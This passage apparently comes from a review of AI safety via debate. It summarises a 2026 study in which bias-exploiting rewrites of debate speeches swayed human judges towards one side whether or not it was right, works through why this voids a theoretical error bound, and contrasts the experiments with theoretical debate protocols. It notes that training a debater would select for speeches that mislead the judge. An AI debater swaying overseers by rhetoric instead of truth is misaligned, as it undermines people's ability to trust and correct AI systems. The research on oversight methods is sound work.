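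*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, all at Brown University, 2026) tested the effect of rhetoric on 369 people. The researchers wrote debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not it was right. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training a debater would also select for speeches that sway the judge.

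Such a bias keeps causing errors as the number of debates grows. If rhetoric made 8.6% of 1,000 verdicts wrong, $k$ would be 86, and Lechner and colleagues' upper bound of $16kd$ mistakes would be 1,376 even for $d=1$. That is more than the number of debates, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Protocols from the theory

None of these experiments uses doubly-efficient debate, the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, or the sampling protocol that replaced it. Elasky and colleagues say their format differs from the first two. Li and colleagues describe the studies of 2023 and 2024 as inspired by the theoretical protocols. They also mention a debate-like method that Shao and others used in large-scale training on mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

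In the experiments, the judge reads a transcript and decides which answer is right, whereas in the newer protocols the debaters narrow the dispute to one step or sub-claim, and the judge's verdict on that decides the debate. An experiment in which a long critique misleads the judge therefore does not refute the theorems about these protocols, which do not require the judge to weigh the critique as a whole. The experiments do test assumptions that the protocols share, such as that the opponent can find a flaw and that the judge can assess a simple claim correctly. The results so far on both assumptions depend heavily on the models, the task and the judge.
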